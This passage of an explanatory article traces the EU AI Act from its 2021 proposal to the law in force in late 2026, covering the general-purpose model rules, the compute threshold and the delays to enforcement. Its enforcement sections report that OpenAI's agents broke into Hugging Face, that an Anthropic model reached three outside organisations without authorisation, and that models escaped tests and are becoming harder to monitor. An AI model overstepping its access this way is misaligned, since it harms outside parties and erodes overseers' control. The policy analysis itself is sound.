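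He then compares neural networks with other groups of simple or connected parts. He writes that consciousness arises in the human brain because the colony of cells is big enough. Ant colonies show "emergent" behaviour, which comes from the ants interacting, but seem to have very little consciousness. Human societies have shared beliefs and sentiments, which the sociologist Émile Durkheim called a collective consciousness. Generative AI learns from the internet, so it reflects the beliefs of the society that wrote its content, including those of its mobs.

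García Higuera considers whether a network of computers could develop its own consciousness. He answers that such a network would be far from individual consciousness because it would be more like a society than a brain, partly because computers can also follow rules imposed from above. But societies produce mobs, and he worries that generative AI could magnify false or biased information in unpredictable ways. He therefore wants AI regulation to be closely linked to rules on data and liability, and expects the AI Act to help show whether further laws are needed.

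The European Parliament's description of the episode says that AI tools could "develop consciousness and spark emergent behaviour", which is unpredictable by definition "and therefore potentially unsafe". These are two separate claims, and the one about consciousness is weaker. García Higuera lists several definitions of consciousness but offers no test for it, and size alone is a doubtful explanation of why brains are conscious. Durkheim's term does not support the claim either, because a chatbot can repeat a society's beliefs without experiencing anything. The science is still unsettled. SciTechDaily quotes Axel Cleeremans, who co-wrote a 2025 review of the field, on the consequences of understanding "and perhaps creating" consciousness.

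The claim about unpredictability does not depend on whether AI is conscious. The ants in García Higuera's own example have hardly any consciousness, yet they behave in emergent ways. People could also see that the break-in by OpenAI's agents was dangerous without deciding whether the agents were conscious. Unpredictable behaviour is also not always unsafe. It can injure someone when forklift software makes an odd decision, but it does no harm when a chatbot puts an odd sentence in a poem.

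The two claims raise different questions for legislators. If AI systems are unpredictable, legislators need to provide for testing, monitoring, human oversight and compensation for victims. If a system were conscious, they would need to consider whether people owe it any protection, which García Higuera does not discuss. His case for revisiting the law therefore rests on unpredictability and bad data. The adopted AI Act addresses part of that case with rules for general-purpose models, but the withdrawn AI liability directive would have supplied much of the link to liability that he asked for.

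## How the law changed after the 2021 episode

The EPRS blog page for "Artificial intelligence act" still has the December 2021 recording alongside a written summary of the adopted law, which Madiega last updated on 2 September 2024. EPRS reissued the briefing in June 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, but the last edition predates the Digital Omnibus on AI and still gives the original dates for high-risk systems. The current dates are in a separate EPRS implementation timeline, updated on 21 October 2026.

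### Parliament's position and the dispute over foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost a year after the episode, and by January 2023 the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains why such systems were difficult for legislators. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, and a model that can draft a contract, write code and mark an essay has no single purpose. The Council settled its position within days of ChatGPT's release, but Parliament had another six months to react to the new technology.

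Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. Before the vote, Madiega (2023) had briefed MEPs in *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act*. Parliament's position lengthened the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It also added duties for "foundation models", which developers train on very large amounts of data and others can adapt to many tasks.

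Under Parliament's text, the developer of a foundation model would have had to identify risks early, test the model more thoroughly and document it, however customers later used it. The tests were to cover performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity. Gstrein and colleagues describe one aim as dealing with problems such as language bias during development. A flaw in a foundation model can pass into every product built on it, and the companies building those products often cannot fix the flaw themselves.

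Negotiators from the three institutions met in June, July, September, October and December 2023. That autumn, France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's approach, which gave more weight to fundamental rights than the Commission's had. General-purpose AI was one of the most controversial subjects. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct to binding rules for the models themselves, partly out of concern for European developers.

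The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. They kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but reserved the stricter ones for the most capable, and they let providers use codes of practice to show that they comply. The adopted text no longer uses the term "foundation model". Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### Changes to the definition, the bans and the high-risk rules

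The adopted Act has no annex of AI techniques. Its definition follows the OECD's and covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs. As Madiega notes, it is not meant to cover simpler traditional software. This largely addresses the Big Data Value Association's complaint about sorting algorithms. But a recruitment tool that awards points under hand-written rules, which the draft could have covered, probably falls outside the Act. Smuha and others had wanted the law to cover this kind of tool.

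The list of bans grew from four to eight, and some of the changes match what critics had asked for in 2021. The ban on social scoring now applies to private companies as well as public authorities, as BEUC wanted. AccessNow got part of its ban on emotion recognition: employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans:

- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
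- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation

Live facial recognition by police in public spaces remains banned with exceptions.

Parliament obtained an exception under which a system in one of the listed areas does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, so the CV-screening tool in the earlier example would stay high-risk because it evaluates applicants on their personal characteristics. Some organisations must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

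Most providers still check their own high-risk systems, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objection still applies. The filter arguably strengthens it, since the provider is also the first to judge whether its system poses a significant risk.

### The rules for general-purpose AI models

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and be suitable for building into other systems. Such models typically learn from large amounts of unlabelled data by self-supervision, for example by predicting the next word in a text. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A general-purpose AI *system* is a product based on such a model, as ChatGPT is based on a GPT model.

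Every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation up to date
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, including the technical documentation. The second duty partly addresses the European Enterprises Alliance's worry about customers who use a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose. The customer still has to meet the high-risk requirements, but the model's provider must supply information that helps the customer do so.

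#### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it could cause harm on a large scale. Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act uses computation as a stand-in. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions or multiplications), the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission. The provider can argue that the model is an exception.

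Developers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Training an imaginary model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. Halving the number of parameters and using the same text would lower the estimate to 6 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

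Madiega mistakenly explains the threshold as operations "per second", but it is the total number of operations used in training. If 10,000 chips each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would take about 35 days to train the larger model. A computer would need to be about 2.5 million times as fast as all those chips together to perform 10²⁵ operations in one second.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker considers the threshold too high, according to the same briefing. For example, the smaller model above might be almost as capable as the larger one, yet its developer would have only the basic duties. Better training methods make this more likely, because developers can get the same capability from less computation.

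Defenders of the threshold reply that it only creates a presumption. The Commission can classify a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold as technology advances. Computation is also a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts. This reply is legally sound, but it relies on the Commission noticing a dangerous model that nobody had to report.

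#### The added duties and who enforces them

Providers of models with systemic risk must continuously assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and document and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

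The European Commission notes that most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties. A provider that does not follow an approved code must show in some other way that it complies. The code is weaker than a harmonised standard, because only a provider that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

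The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for model providers. It also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. Individuals can now use an online tool to report suspected breaches by systems the AI Office supervises. This partly answers the objection by Ebers and others that people affected by AI had no right to complain.

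The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission may not have enough staff to do this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose AI by 2030.

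### What applies now and what applies later

In June 2025, Marcelin and Killmayer expected the Act to take full effect by 2027 (*AI Act implementation timeline*). The version the European Parliament published on 21 October 2026 gives August 2028.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on governance and on most penalties |
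| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement begins, including fines for model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudifier" apps; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
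| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the rules for Annex III systems, due in August 2026, by 16 months and the rules for products, due in August 2027, by 12 months. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The EPRS timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation, but this cannot be right for Parliament, whose plenary voted on 16 June, according to the European Parliament. The amendments were in force by 29 July, when the law firm Orrick published its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

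The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many governments were also late in appointing their national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) lists both problems.

Companies can comply without standards, but they then have to work out for themselves how accurate or robust a system must be, and a regulator may disagree. That is a reasonable case for waiting, but it means that people such as job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection against biased ranking tools. A further delay is possible, because by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

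Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told the plenary that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while the other, Michael McNamara of the liberal Renew group, stressed that the amendment preserved the Act's structure (European Parliament press release). The press release supports both descriptions, because the amendment also adds a ban. Since 2 December 2026, it has barred providers from selling AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A general image generator can stay on the market if its provider builds in adequate safeguards against such use. Using a system for these purposes is also illegal.

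The other changes mostly reduce companies' obligations. AI in machinery now has to comply only with the safety rules for machines, which must give equivalent protection. That probably includes the driverless forklift from the liability example. Features that only assist users or improve performance no longer make a product high-risk automatically, as long as a failure would not endanger anyone. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized get some of the exemptions that smaller companies have. Providers may also process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

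### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office had been holding technical discussions with model providers for a year when its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It then sent more than 30 providers its first formal requests for information about security and copyright, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

After incidents with AI agents that summer, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, since the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

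In October, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

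It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. In principle, the Act does not apply to a model before its provider puts it on the market or into service, so a company could argue that the AI Office has no authority over an unreleased model in an internal test.

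But under the Commission's guidance, providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty starts before release. The argument would also be much weaker for a model already on sale in the EU, because its provider must manage the model's risks and report serious incidents. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

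The Commission has since asked the two companies for more details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In an open letter, three policy organisations, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report about their computing power and test results. Critics raised a similar concern about self-assessment in 2021, and it is stronger here because the strictest duties depend on the provider's own figure for training computation. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

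### The 2021 episode compared with the law in force

The middle column follows the Commission's proposal and the November 2021 edition of Madiega's briefing. In the last column, the top fine for banned practices comes from PwC's *The EU AI Act Explained*.

| | Proposal at the time of the episode | Law in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software developed with a technique listed in an annex, including statistical and logic-based approaches | Machine-based systems that infer how to generate outputs; not meant to cover simpler traditional software |
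| Prohibitions | Four: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police, with exceptions | Nine: broader versions of the first three, the police ban with exceptions, four new bans from 2024 and the "nudifier" ban from 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and other matters, mostly checked by the provider itself | Similar requirements, plus a filter for systems without significant risk and a fundamental rights assessment by some users; not yet applicable |
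| General-purpose models | No separate rules | Documentation, copyright and transparency duties for all, with some open-source exemptions; risk management and incident reporting for models with systemic risk |
| Highest fines | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models |
| Dates | Most rules two years after entry into force, with no date yet known | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 |
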